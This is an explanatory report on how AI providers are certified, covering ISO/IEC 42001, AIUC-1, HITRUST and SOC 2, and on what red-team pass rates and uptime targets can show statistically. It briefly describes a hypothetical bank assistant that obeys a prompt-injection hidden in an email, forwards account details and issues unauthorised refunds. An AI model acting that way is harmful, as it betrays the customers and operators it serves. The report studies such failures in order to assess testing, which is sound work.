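# Certifying AI model providers through red-team tests and service-level targets: what such schemes can and cannot show

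## What a certificate for an AI provider claims

Certification is a statement by a body other than the provider that a named product or organisation meets stated criteria. Companies have long bought such statements for their factories, food lines and computer security. The usual reasons, according to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), are that a certificate adds credibility and that the law or a contract requires one in some industries. In 2023 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, and companies can now get certified to it.

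Some applicants are model providers, companies that develop an AI model or serve it to others. Schemes for certifying them can draw on adversarial test results, a provider's reports about its own models, and commitments about uptime and speed. This evidence comes from security testing, corporate disclosure, and the running of large websites, fields that use some of the same words for different things. A reader who assumes a word means the same thing in each field can badly misread a certificate.

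### From criteria to certificate

Every scheme has an owner, the body that writes its criteria and rules. The owner may be a government authority, a trade association or even the certifier itself, according to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard that defines the field's terms. Someone then selects which model version, records and sample of inputs to examine, and testers and auditors gather the facts. A test determines one or more characteristics by a set procedure. A laboratory might, for example, send 500 hostile prompts to a model and count the harmful answers. In an audit, which is broader, the auditor collects information about a company or product, perhaps by reading its incident log and interviewing its engineers, and judges how far it meets each requirement. A reviewer then checks whether the evidence is suitable and sufficient, someone decides whether to certify,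 and the certifier issues the certificate if the decision is favourable.

In its draft guidelines for schemes, ISO/IEC (2025) says that a test result pertains only to the items tested, while the final statement can cover the entire object. In the example, the laboratory tested the model on 500 prompts, but the certificate is about the model itself. Only the reviewer's judgement that the sample was good enough justifies going from one to the other, and the draft treats the decision that follows from that judgement as the defining activity of the whole process. Some schemes stop at testing and never issue a statement of conformity, so a laboratory report on its own is not a certificate.

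Attestation is the general term for issuing such a statement. A statement the provider makes about itself is called a declaration, or self-declaration. Attestation by an independent body with no interest in the product as a user is called certification. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that a certifier or tester is competent, impartial and consistent in specific kinds of assessment. A customer who inspects its own supplier is a "second party", and the vocabulary has no special name for the statement that customer might issue.

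If a provider hires a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control, ISO/IEC still counts the work as the provider's own, so the result is a declaration rather than a certification. The distinction depends on control, and the definition does not specify who pays. No attestation is by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

Ordinary usage is looser than this. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists ISO certificates under "attestation reports" in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), together with SOC 2 reports, in which accountants give an opinion on a service company's controls. That is defensible, since certification is a type of attestation, but a reader cannot tell from the word "attestation" alone who vouches for the statement.

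For example, the AI provider Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001 (Anthropic, 2025). The certification body was Schellman Compliance, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited. ISO and IEC wrote the standard but took no part in the check, and ISO does not certify anyone.

Other schemes divide the roles differently. Under AIUC-1, a scheme for AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools), the auditing firm Sensiba writes the audit report and sends it to the scheme's owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which issues the certificate. An auditor's advertised accreditations may be for a different scheme. BSI, another firm that audits for AIUC-1, calls itself "triple accredited" on its sales page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, but all three accreditations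 are for ISO/IEC 42001.

### What the certificate is about

A bank that runs a customer assistant on a model rented from a provider could have at least four AI certificates on file. One might cover the model. Another might cover the assistant, which is the model plus the instructions, data, software tools and permissions the bank gives it. A third might cover a management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which a company handles AI. A fourth might cover a whole company, including all its offices and product lines. All four could mention AI and carry the name of a respectable auditor.

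Readers easily confuse a certificate for a management system with one for the AI itself, and sellers do little to prevent it. ServiceNow, a business-software company that builds AI products on its own and other firms' models, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in 2025. In the announcement, *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system*, Elmer (2025) wrote that the certification "validates that ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards" and told customers about the benefits of "certified AI services". The announcement's footnote, however, limits the certificate's scope to the management system that supports ServiceNow's AI, under a statement of applicability (the document that lists which of the standard's controls apply) dated 22 August 2025.

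The gap matters because an auditor could find a management system in order without putting a single hostile prompt to a ServiceNow agent. By Elmer's own summary, the standard requires structured governance, ethical principles, risk management and continuous improvement. The headline correctly names the management system, but a customer who read only the main text might well believe that somebody independent had tested the agents and found them safe.

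This confusion long predates AI certification. FMLink's *ISO updates guidelines for organizations publicizing their ISO certification* (2003) reported that ISO had warned holders of its quality and environmental certificates not to display the marks in ways that readers might take as a claim about the product. The certification company Bureau Veritas gives clients the same rule for a longer list of standards, including information security: the mark covers the management system, not the products.

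A certificate for a model can mislead in a similar way when a reader takes it to cover a product built on that model. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot show whether a configured deployment is under proper control. AIUC has a commercial reason to say this, because it sells certification of deployed agents, but the point is sound. Suppose the bank's assistant can issue refunds and the bank has set no limit on the amount. No test of the model alone would reveal the missing limit, because the fault is in the bank's configuration.

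### The terms for the evidence

"Red team" is an old name for a group that plays the attacker in an exercise. In AI, the term covers most deliberate attempts, manual or automated, to make a system misbehave. The examples in the table do not describe actual providers.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team test suite | A set of adversarial inputs or scenarios meant to make a system misbehave, with a rule for scoring the responses | 500 prompts that ask for help with fraud, and a grader who marks each answer harmful or harmless |
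| Pass rate | The share of tests in which the system did not produce a scored failure | 5 harmful answers to 500 prompts, a pass rate of 99 percent |
| Transparency report | A provider's published account of its tests, safeguards, incidents or policies | The "system card" that a developer issues with a new model |
| Service-level indicator (SLI) | A measured quantity | The share of June's requests that the service answered without error |
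| Service-level objective (SLO) | A target for an indicator over a period | At least 99.9 percent of requests each month |
| Service-level agreement (SLA) | A contract that attaches a remedy to missing a service level | A credit of 10 percent of the monthly bill if the figure drops below 99.9 percent |

Real test suites are broader than the one in the table. *AILuminate*, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, defamation, privacy and specialised advice. In any suite, the pass rate depends on the scoring rule as much as on the prompts. A grader who counts only complete instructions for a crime as failures will report a higher pass rate than one who also counts partial help.

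The service-level terms come from the engineers who keep large websites running. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter from the company's handbook on the subject, recommends defining an indicator as the number of good events divided by the number of all events, so that it always falls between 0 and 100 percent. The gap between the objective and 100 percent is the "error budget". A service with a 99.9 percent objective that receives 3 million requests in four weeks can fail 3,000 of them and still meet its target. An outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of that budget.

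### Safety, security and reliability

Safety is how well a provider keeps its system from hurting people, whether or not anyone intended the harm. Security is how well the provider protects the system from attackers, who may try a jailbreak (wording that gets a model to drop its refusals) or a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in a web page or email that the system reads and obeys). The two overlap because attacks often end in harm, but a system can be unsafe without an attacker, as when a model invents a dangerous drug dose for an honest patient.

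Reliability has two very different meanings. For Google's engineers it is the level of service that users get, which in practice mostly means availability (whether the service answers) and latency (how fast it answers). In the handbook's worked example, any response counts as a success unless it carries a server-error code. In AIUC-1, as the Cloud Security Alliance describes it, testers assess reliability by looking for hallucinations (confident false statements) and unauthorised tool calls. MLCommons likewise puts "risk and reliability" in the name of a benchmark that measures how a model answers dangerous requests.

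The same incident can be classified differently under each heading. Suppose the bank's assistant opens an email containing a hidden instruction to forward a customer's account details, and follows it. This is a security failure, and for the customer it is also a safety failure. The unauthorised tool call would also count against reliability under AIUC-1's headings. The engineers' dashboard would record a successful request, because the server returned a normal response promptly.

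The two trades overlap slightly. Google also lists correctness among the things a service-level indicator can measure, and suggests feeding a system data with known right answers and counting the matches. That works for a league table in a phone game, but for open-ended conversation somebody first has to decide what the right answer is, which brings back all the difficulties of a test suite. "Availability" and "correct behaviour" are safer terms for a certificate than "reliability" alone, which could mean either.

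### An example certificate

The following certificate is invented, as are its holder and its auditor. A model provider serves a model to customers over the internet and holds a certificate on these terms:

- Testers ran 3,000 red-team tests and recorded no critical failure, "critical" being the most serious grade in the suite's scoring rule.
- The provider commits to 99.9 percent uptime a month.
- The provider commits to a median speed above 50 tokens a second in 99 percent of five-minute windows.
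- The provider has published a transparency report.
- The provider chose the auditor and pays its fees.
- The service handles 10 million requests a day.

A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. To check the speed commitment, an engineer finds the median speed of all requests in each five-minute window, then calculates the share of windows in which the median exceeds 50.

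### Questions for any certificate

A certificate should say what it covers precisely enough for a reader to recognise it. For a deployed system, AIUC wants the record to identify the exact configuration and the limits within which the owner has approved its use. For a provider's management system, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that the audit covered the training environments, the data pipelines and the infrastructure that serves the model, all of which an audit of head office alone would miss.

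"Independently assessed" could mean 3,000 attacks on a live system or an afternoon spent reading policy documents. To know what the testers and auditors did, a reader needs the version of the criteria, the date and scope of the tests, and any unresolved findings.

Readers of a certificate need to know who certified the provider, who accredited the certifier, and what other dealings each has with the provider. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which the Indian accreditation board NABCB uses to vet certifiers of AI management systems, reproduces a rule on such dealings from the standard ISO/IEC 42006. A certifier must not give its client company-specific advice as a consultant, because it could then end up auditing its own recommendations.

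Whether a certificate still holds may be the hardest of the questions for AI, because providers update models often. A certificate may carry an expiry date, or the certifier may maintain it through surveillance, which means repeating some of the checks at intervals. Under ISO/IEC's draft, schemes should also set out how far the object can change before someone has to assess it again. AIUC's list of changes that should prompt at least a targeted reassessment includes a new model version, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), altered safety settings, new tools or permissions, and a change in external threats. A certifier can also suspend or withdraw a certificate before it expires, and a buyer's copy will not show this. Public registers help a little. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), for example, has an entry for ISO/IEC 42001, but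 a reader still has to go to the certificate itself and the body that issued it for the scope and current status.

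## The main certification schemes and what each requires

An AI provider that wants a certificate in late 2026 can choose among several schemes. AIUC-1 covers a particular AI agent and includes adversarial tests, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system around a company's AI. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes a catalogue of controls with separate instructions for auditing model providers. HITRUST certifies the cybersecurity of AI systems, and accountants write SOC 2 reports on a company's controls. As far as their documents show, none of these schemes requires everything in the example certificate, which has a red-team result, a transparency report and targets for uptime and speed.

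### What AIUC-1 requires

The AIUC-1 standard is public, although most descriptions of it come from companies that hold the certificate or sell audits for it. The text of the 15 July 2026 release accompanies *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board. The release lists 53 numbered requirements, but AIUC has retired two and merged their content into others, leaving 51.

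The requirements fall into six domains. Accountability is the largest, with 15 requirements covering areas such as failure plans, activity logs and supplier checks. Safety has 12, mostly about harmful or out-of-scope outputs, and security has 10, about attacks and access. Data and privacy has eight. Reliability has four, on hallucinations and tool calls, and society has two, on the misuse of AI for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

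The number of controls is harder to confirm. *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, written by Limebear for ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate, gives a total of 130, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional. The text that AIUC filed gives no such total. It lists about 180 activities that a company "should" or "may" carry out, grouped by requirement, and leaves the official list of mandatory items to an online registry. The 130 probably counts the registry's evidence items, each of which can cover several activities.

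A company does not have to meet all 51 requirements. AIUC works out which ones apply from the agent's capabilities, architecture and setting, so a voice agent and a code-writing agent can hold the same certificate after meeting different lists. At least five requirements are optional in any case, according to AIUC:

- flagging high-risk outputs for human review
- monitoring outputs across the risk categories
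- letting users give feedback and intervene in real time
- running a quality management system
- keeping model cards and similar documents on how the system works

AIUC-1 does not require certified companies to publish a transparency report. AIUC used to have a separate requirement called "Share transparency reports", but in early 2026 it merged this into the optional requirement on model cards, under which companies "may" have a policy for sharing the documents with outsiders. Under another requirement, companies should limit what they disclose about model architectures, training data, system configurations and performance metrics, so that attackers have less information to use. A company could therefore meet the standard and publish almost nothing about its tests. The transparency report on the example certificate would go beyond what AIUC-1 requires of the provider.

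### What the testers look for

Six of the 51 requirements call for outsiders to test how the AI behaves. They cover adversarial robustness, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, customer-defined risks, hallucinations and tool calls. The testing should take place at least every three months. For adversarial robustness, AIUC gives jailbreaks, prompt injections and simulated malicious tool calls as examples. Most of the other requirements concern policies, records and technical safeguards, which an auditor can check by looking at documents and system settings.

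In its submission, AIUC works through the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, a case similar to the bank's assistant from the previous section, which could issue refunds without any limit. The evidence includes the settings that restrict which tools the agent can call, the transaction limits, and the records of past calls. Testers then try to make the agent exceed its authority. An auditor could spot the bank's missing limit in the settings even if no tester asked for an enormous refund. However, human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so the bank could leave it out.

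AIUC publishes no numerical pass mark, and its requirements set no minimum number of tests or maximum failure rate. In the refund case, the assessment report lists the acceptance criteria, the findings, any repairs and retests, and the remaining risk. Each assessment presumably has some threshold, but a buyer would need the report to learn what it was. The only percentage in the standard appears in an example of a system update that needs formal approval, one that raises or lowers performance on evaluations by 10 percent.

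The standard does not require outside tests for the most dangerous kinds of misuse. Under the two society requirements, a company should supply the results of the foundation model developer's own tests. One requirement covers offensive cyber capabilities, and the other covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Blocking or monitoring such requests itself is optional for the company. Relying on the developer's tests is practical for a company that rents its model, since few software vendors have the expertise to test for knowledge of biological weapons. But on these subjects, the certificate is then based on what the developer reported about itself. If the developer were also the applicant, it would be supplying the evidence for its own certificate.

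The scheme also fits some model providers badly. AIUC describes AIUC-1 as a standard for identified agentic systems, and applicants must vet the developer of the underlying model as a supplier. The provider in the example certificate only serves a model to customers over the internet, so it is unclear whether it could apply without also having an agent to submit.

### From scoping to certificate

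The applicant first chooses which agents to put forward. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide from the first firm authorised to audit for the scheme, suggests starting with the agents that act most autonomously, have access to the most sensitive data or could do the most damage. AIUC's team then collects policies, technical documents and test procedures, looks for gaps, and works with the applicant to close them, for example by updating a policy or adding a technical safeguard. Next, AIUC tests the system with adversarial scenarios, looking for hallucinations, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and other failures. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the system meets the standard. The whole process takes most applicants four to eight weeks.

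AIUC has a commercial interest in certification, and it helps applicants prepare for tests that it runs itself. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and does no consulting.

Accounts differ on who decides whether to issue the certificate. Limebear writes that the auditor does. AIUC, the better authority on its own scheme, says that the auditor assesses the controls, while AIUC carries out the technical evaluations and issues the certificate after reviewing all the material.

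Because of this division of work, the auditor named in an announcement may not have tested the agent. BSI, for instance, offers only the "Operational Controls Audit" for AIUC-1, which covers governance, policies, processes and controls, so when BSI is the auditor, someone else runs the attacks on the agent.

The certificate is valid for 12 months, according to Limebear. The requirements do not set a term, but AIUC's submission mentions annual reassessment. The technical tests recur at least every quarter during that year. AIUC's submission does not explain what happens to a certificate if the agent does badly in a retest, so a buyer should ask. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Intercom, which sells a customer service agent called Fin. Two companies certified six months apart may therefore have met different criteria for the same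 certificate.

Companies that build on a certified platform have fewer requirements left to meet. ElevenLabs sells a platform for building voice agents, ElevenAgents, and Limebear writes that its customers start with up to 75 percent of the certification requirements already met. One customer, the Italian property site Immobiliare.it, got its voice agent certified in four weeks, and its engineers spent less than two hours configuring the tests. Some of this reduction is reasonable, because the platform's encryption, for example, doesn't need to be checked again for each customer. The remaining requirements may still matter most for a particular agent, since only the customer decides which data and tools to give it.

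### How holders announce their results

On 30 July 2026 Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms and in-house legal teams, announced its AIUC-1 certification. Harvey's *The First Certified AI Agents in Legal* (2026) reports that its platform went through more than 3,000 unique tests "with zero critical failures". The tests drew on a taxonomy of 86 risk categories and 73 attack categories. The example certificate makes nearly the same claim, and readers need to know several other things before relying on either.

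The announcement does not define "critical". Under AIUC-1, a company should set severity grades to suit its own context and risk tolerance. The testers may have used Harvey's grades or a common AIUC scale, and the same failure might be critical on one and serious on the other. Harvey also does not give the number of failures below the critical grade. Even with zero critical failures, the testers could have found a few hundred lesser ones, such as invented case citations that they graded as moderate.

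It is also unclear how the tests were spread over the 86 risk categories. An even spread would mean about 35 tests in each. Trying each of the 73 types of attack once on every type of risk would take 86 × 73 = 6,278 tests, about twice the 3,000 that Harvey reports. Many of those pairings may make no sense, so this does not show that the testing was thin. But some risks could have had very few tests, and readers cannot tell which ones from the total.

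Harvey's announcement also names the company's "agentic platform" as the certified product without giving a version, model or configuration. It does not give the test dates or say whether testers found critical failures in an earlier round that Harvey then fixed. It credits Schellman with conducting the certification but does not mention that AIUC runs the technical tests under the scheme's rules. The announcement is a short post on the company's blog, though, and Harvey directs customers to an online portal where they can inspect its independent assessments and may find some of the missing details.

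ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories. Limebear describes the tests as "demonstrating robustness" but does not give a count of failures of any grade. Harvey reports 86 categories, so the two companies may well be counting at different levels of detail, and the totals do not show that ElevenLabs faced a harder examination. Limebear also writes that AIUC-1 produces pass and fail rates for each risk category. Those rates would be far more useful to a buyer than a total, but neither company publishes them in its account.

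### ISO/IEC 42001

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines how a company manages its AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes two stages. In the first, an accredited certification body reviews the management system's documents and design. In the second, it evaluates whether the system works in practice, including how the company handles AI risks, governance and controls. The certificate is valid for three years, with annual audits in between. Any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI can apply, so a model developer and a bank that rents its model could each be certified.

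Harvey also obtained this certificate earlier in 2026. When it announced a newer certificate, it wrote that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, by comparison, includes no independent test of the model, for example to see whether it invents facts or gives in to a hostile request. Harvey was promoting the newer certificate, but the comparison fits the two audit stages. The auditor may well ask whether the company tests its models and what it does with the results, but neither stage includes running those tests.

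There is still a case for certifying the management system. A red-team test covers one version of a system at one time, and the provider may replace that version within months. A well-run management system should ensure that somebody tests the replacement, reviews the findings and has the authority to delay a release. But a provider could release several models between annual audits, and the certifier would see only the records of how it handled them.

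Companies often hold both certificates or plan to. Schellman, which sells audits for both, suggests that a company with a mature governance programme start with ISO/IEC 42001, and that one with strong technical safeguards but little formal governance start with AIUC-1. A company that follows this advice starts with what it already does well, so a buyer who sees only one certificate should ask about what the other one covers, where the company may be weaker.

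### The AI Controls Matrix and the STAR registry

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of controls for AI systems, with a separate document, *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, for auditing those who supply models. One control requires a provider to have a process for managing its audits, from planning and risk analysis to remediation schedules and the review of past reports. Under the guidelines, auditors also verify the contracts that govern datasets and the licensing of model outputs, and assess whether safeguards such as bias mitigation and the tracking of consent for data are in place. The matrix and guidelines suit a model provider better than AIUC-1 does, because the provider controls training data and licences, while a company that builds agents on another company's model has little say over them. In these steps the auditor checks that safeguards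 exist, which is weaker evidence than a test of how well they work.

Under the guidelines, auditors should also review SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 or similar reports where a provider has them. Ignoring an earlier audit would be wasteful, but relying on it means that two documents in a buyer's file can depend on the same work. A provider with three certificates has therefore not necessarily gone through three separate examinations.

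In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies listed in its public STAR registry could add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. The mark helps buyers find certified companies, but it only reflects AIUC's decision and involves no further test. The Alliance is also not a disinterested observer, since it is one of the technical contributors to AIUC-1. Readers should also check whether the answers in an entry came from an outside auditor or from the provider itself.

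### HITRUST and SOC 2

HITRUST, an American certification organisation best known in health care, offers an AI certification that deals with cybersecurity. Under a draft requirement, companies must carry out security assessments of their AI systems, such as red teaming or penetration testing, at least once a year. The assessments must consider threats specific to AI, including poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and model inversion (using a model's outputs to reconstruct that data), and companies must treat the risks they find. Companies organise the assessments, and the HITRUST assessor examines their policies and evidence of their procedures.

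"Red teaming" therefore has a narrower meaning for HITRUST than it does in AIUC-1. A HITRUST assessor would check whether an attacker could corrupt a hospital's AI system or extract patient records from it. The resulting cybersecurity certificate would not show whether the same system gives wrong drug doses to patients who use it in good faith.

SOC 2 is older than the AI schemes and much more familiar to corporate buyers. In a Type II report, an independent auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's controls worked effectively over a stated period, usually six to twelve months, according to *What is the AIUC-1 standard?*, a guide from the AI vendor Fini. Covering a period is an advantage over testing on a single day. But the audit covers the company's infrastructure and processes and, as Limebear notes, does not deal with how an AI behaves.

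SOC 2 is still the scheme that best fits the uptime commitment on the example certificate. A company can ask its auditor to include availability, an optional category in the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' criteria. The criteria set no minimum uptime. The auditor considers whether the company's controls support the level of service the company itself has promised, so providers promising 99 percent and 99.9 percent uptime can both receive a clean report.

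### The schemes compared

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Controls Matrix | HITRUST AI certification | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | AIUC, with outside contributors | ISO and IEC | Cloud Security Alliance | HITRUST | American Institute of Certified Public Accountants |
| Who tests or audits | AIUC tests the agent; an auditor assesses the controls | An accredited certification body | An auditor using the guidelines | The company arranges security tests; an assessor examines the evidence | An independent accounting firm |
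| Who issues the result | AIUC | The certification body | Varies; the STAR registry lists certificates from other schemes | HITRUST | The accounting firm, as a report |
| What the result covers | An identified AI agent and the controls around it | A management system | A model provider's controls, under the guidelines for providers | The cybersecurity of an AI system | A company's controls over a stated period |
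| Does anyone test the AI's behaviour? | Yes, at least every three months | Not as part of the audit | The audit steps described above check only that safeguards exist | Yes, for security, at least once a year | No |
| Is there a public numerical pass mark for behaviour? | No | No | None in the steps described above | None in the red-teaming requirement | No |
| Does uptime or latency count? | No uptime requirement; latency appears once, in an optional control | Not in the two audit stages as described above | Not in the steps described above | Not in the red-teaming requirement | Availability is an optional category |

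### Who holds the certificates

The AIUC-1 holders in these examples mostly sell applications. Harvey's product is for lawyers, and Alpharun sells AI sales coaching to insurers, financial firms and health-care companies. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) includes an AIUC-1 entry and describes the certificate as verifying "a specific AI system or product". Intercom and the automation software maker UiPath also sell applications. ElevenLabs develops its own voice models as well, but it obtained the certificate for its agent platform. Anthropic, which is primarily a model developer, announced a certificate in 2025 for its management system under ISO/IEC 42001.

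A bank could easily rent a model from a developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, buy an agent from a vendor with an AIUC-1 certificate, and build its own assistant on the rented model. Neither certificate would include an independent test of that assistant or of the model underneath it. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the developer manages AI, and the AIUC-1 certificate covers the vendor's agent, which may run on another model.

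### Uptime and speed as evidence of safety

None of the scheme documents described above treats uptime or speed as evidence that an AI is safe. AIUC-1 has a reliability domain but does not require a minimum uptime or a maximum response time. Latency appears once in the standard, as an example of what a company may look at when reviewing the filters that screen users' inputs.

The standard allows companies to give up some uptime for safety. They must write failure plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and costly hallucinations, and AIUC lists freezing the system as a possible measure in all three cases. If the bank's assistant began sending customers' account details to strangers, the right response might be to take it offline for a day. The bank would then miss a monthly uptime target of 99.9 percent, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days.

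SOC 2 includes availability, but as a separate category from security. Companies also present different kinds of evidence together to customers. Harvey, for example, lists its SOC 2 report with its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and two ISO certificates for information security and privacy, under a heading about "verifiable trust". Such a list is fine if the reader considers each item separately. The example certificate goes further by combining uptime and speed commitments with the red-team result, although no scheme described here would let a provider use 99.9 percent uptime to make up for a failed safety test.

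## What a red-team pass rate shows

The provider in the example certificate passed 3,000 red-team tests without a critical failure. Its model could still have a serious fault, because a few thousand tests can easily miss a rare one. A model that fails once in every 10,000 requests would pass all 3,000 tests about three times in four. The tests do provide an upper bound on the harm rate, which is the highest rate still compatible with the result.

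### The bound from a clean result

Assume that every test has the same probability p of a scored failure, and that the tests are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The model then passes a single test with probability 1 − p and passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the harm rate, the luckier a clean run would be. By convention, statisticians look for the harm rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

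(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95 percent upper bound. At any higher harm rate, a clean run would happen less than 5 percent of the time. For more than a few dozen tests, the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it in a medical journal in 1983, and it applies to any repeated test. *CORE-RL* (2026), for example, gives the same formula for software that controls a simulated robot, where 45 runs without a failure show with 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent.

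For the example certificate, 3,000 tests without a critical failure give an upper bound of 0.0998 percent on the failure rate, or about one failure in 1,000 requests. The service handles 10 million requests a day, so if its traffic resembles the tests, they cannot rule out about 10,000 critical failures a day.

The figure of 10,000 is the highest number consistent with the test results at this level of confidence. The true number could be ten a day or none. The calculation also assumes that customers send the same mix of requests as the testers did. Red-team prompts are deliberately hostile, unlike most customers' requests, so the failure rate in ordinary use may well be much lower. It could also be higher for kinds of request that the suite leaves out.

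The bound applies to the whole suite and can be much weaker for a single type of harm. As calculated earlier, spreading the tests evenly across Harvey's 86 risk categories gives about 35 tests per category. If the model passes all the tests in one category, the upper bound on its failure rate there is 8.2 percent. The model could fail about one attempt in 12 in that category and still pass every test.

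OpenAI has published a case in which a test result stayed clean while the rate of a rare failure changed in real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared real ChatGPT traffic with the company's "Challenging Prompts", a test set of user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. On extremism, GPT-5 and three later models all had a failure rate of 0.0 percent on the test set. In real traffic, an automated grader found 0.1 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5, then 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 for its successors. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations in total, so the lowest rate can rest on only one or two cases, and the size of the first increase is uncertain. But 4.6 per 100,000 would mean 460 cases a day at the example provider's volume.

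### How much a clean result should change a buyer's mind

A buyer may also want to know how much the tests should increase their trust in the model. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026) offers a way to calculate this. It is a single-author preprint from the research group of APIsec, a security company. Kaur claims no new mathematics and mainly works out what existing formulas mean for safety tests.

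Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model has some elevated harm rate and that it has an acceptable rate half as high. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean run under the first hypothesis divided by the chance under the second:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the more the result favours the acceptable rate. The buyer multiplies the earlier odds of the elevated rate by this ratio to get the new odds. If the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean run on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, has a ratio of 0.77. A buyer who began with even odds would then lower the probability of the elevated rate from 50 percent to about 44 percent. With the 3,000 tests of the example certificate, the ratio is 0.22 and the probability drops to about 18 percent.

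Kaur also calculates the risk of "false certification", the chance that a model with a given harm rate produces no failures. The next table combines three columns from Kaur with the figures for the example certificate.

| True harm rate | Chance of a clean run in 520 tests | In 3,000 tests | In 10,000 tests | In 100,000 tests | Failures a day in 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100,000 |
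| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 74.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 100 |

The share of certified models that are unsafe depends on which models apply as well as on the test, so these percentages alone don't give that share. Suppose 1,000 models apply for a certificate and ten of them fail once in 1,000 requests, while the others never fail. About six of the ten would pass a suite of 520 tests, so about six of the 996 certificates would be wrong. If half of the applicants were unsafe, the same tests would leave more than a third of the certificates wrong.

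### What modest test suites can establish

Kaur also thinks critics who dismiss safety benchmarks have gone too far. A small suite is enough when the harm is fairly common. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 has less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 299 prompts in a test, and seven of the eight public suites Kaur examined are at least that large. Passing all 520 AdvBench prompts is enough to raise the odds that a model is safe by a factor of ten.

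The following table gives the number of clean, independent tests that Kaur calculates for each strength of claim.

| What a clean result supports | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift toward safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification stays below 5 percent | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift toward safety by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
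| Odds shift toward safety by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

With 3,000 tests, the example certificate supports every claim in the first column. It narrowly meets the 5 percent standard for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and supports none of the table's claims about rarer harms.

Ruling out common failures is very useful. A model that failed once in 100 requests would produce 100,000 failures a day for the example provider, and a few hundred tests would almost certainly expose it. With 3,000 tests, the testers could also run 299 in each of ten categories of harm and meet the 5 percent standard at a rate of 1 in 100 in every category. That may be better than running 35 tests in each of 86 categories, at least if the ten categories cover the harms a buyer cares about.

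Certifying one model also takes fewer tests than comparing two. Kaur calculates that testers would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new model fails once in 200 requests when the old one fails once in 100. A suite too small to show an improvement can therefore still be large enough to support a certificate.

Kaur bases the required shift in the odds on how the harm of releasing an unsafe model compares with the harm of an unnecessary delay. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers the release a hundred times worse should want the odds to shift by a factor of 100. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, this takes 9,204 clean tests, about three times as many as the example provider passed.

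The figures in both tables are arithmetically correct, but one of Kaur's arguments in favour of clean results is weaker than it looks. According to Kaur, at an elevated harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. However, a model with that harm rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also suggests that the model is safer than that. Kaur is therefore comparing two results that both favour the model, and no failures will naturally favour it more than one. With 520 prompts, a single failure counts against the model only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27 percent. Kaur mentions this reversal later in the paper, but not where the comparison first appears.

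### The limit on rare harms

For rare harms, the number of tests needed soon becomes impractical. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift belief within a fixed testing budget. Testers cannot raise the ceiling by rescoring or summarising the same results, because this adds no information about the model.

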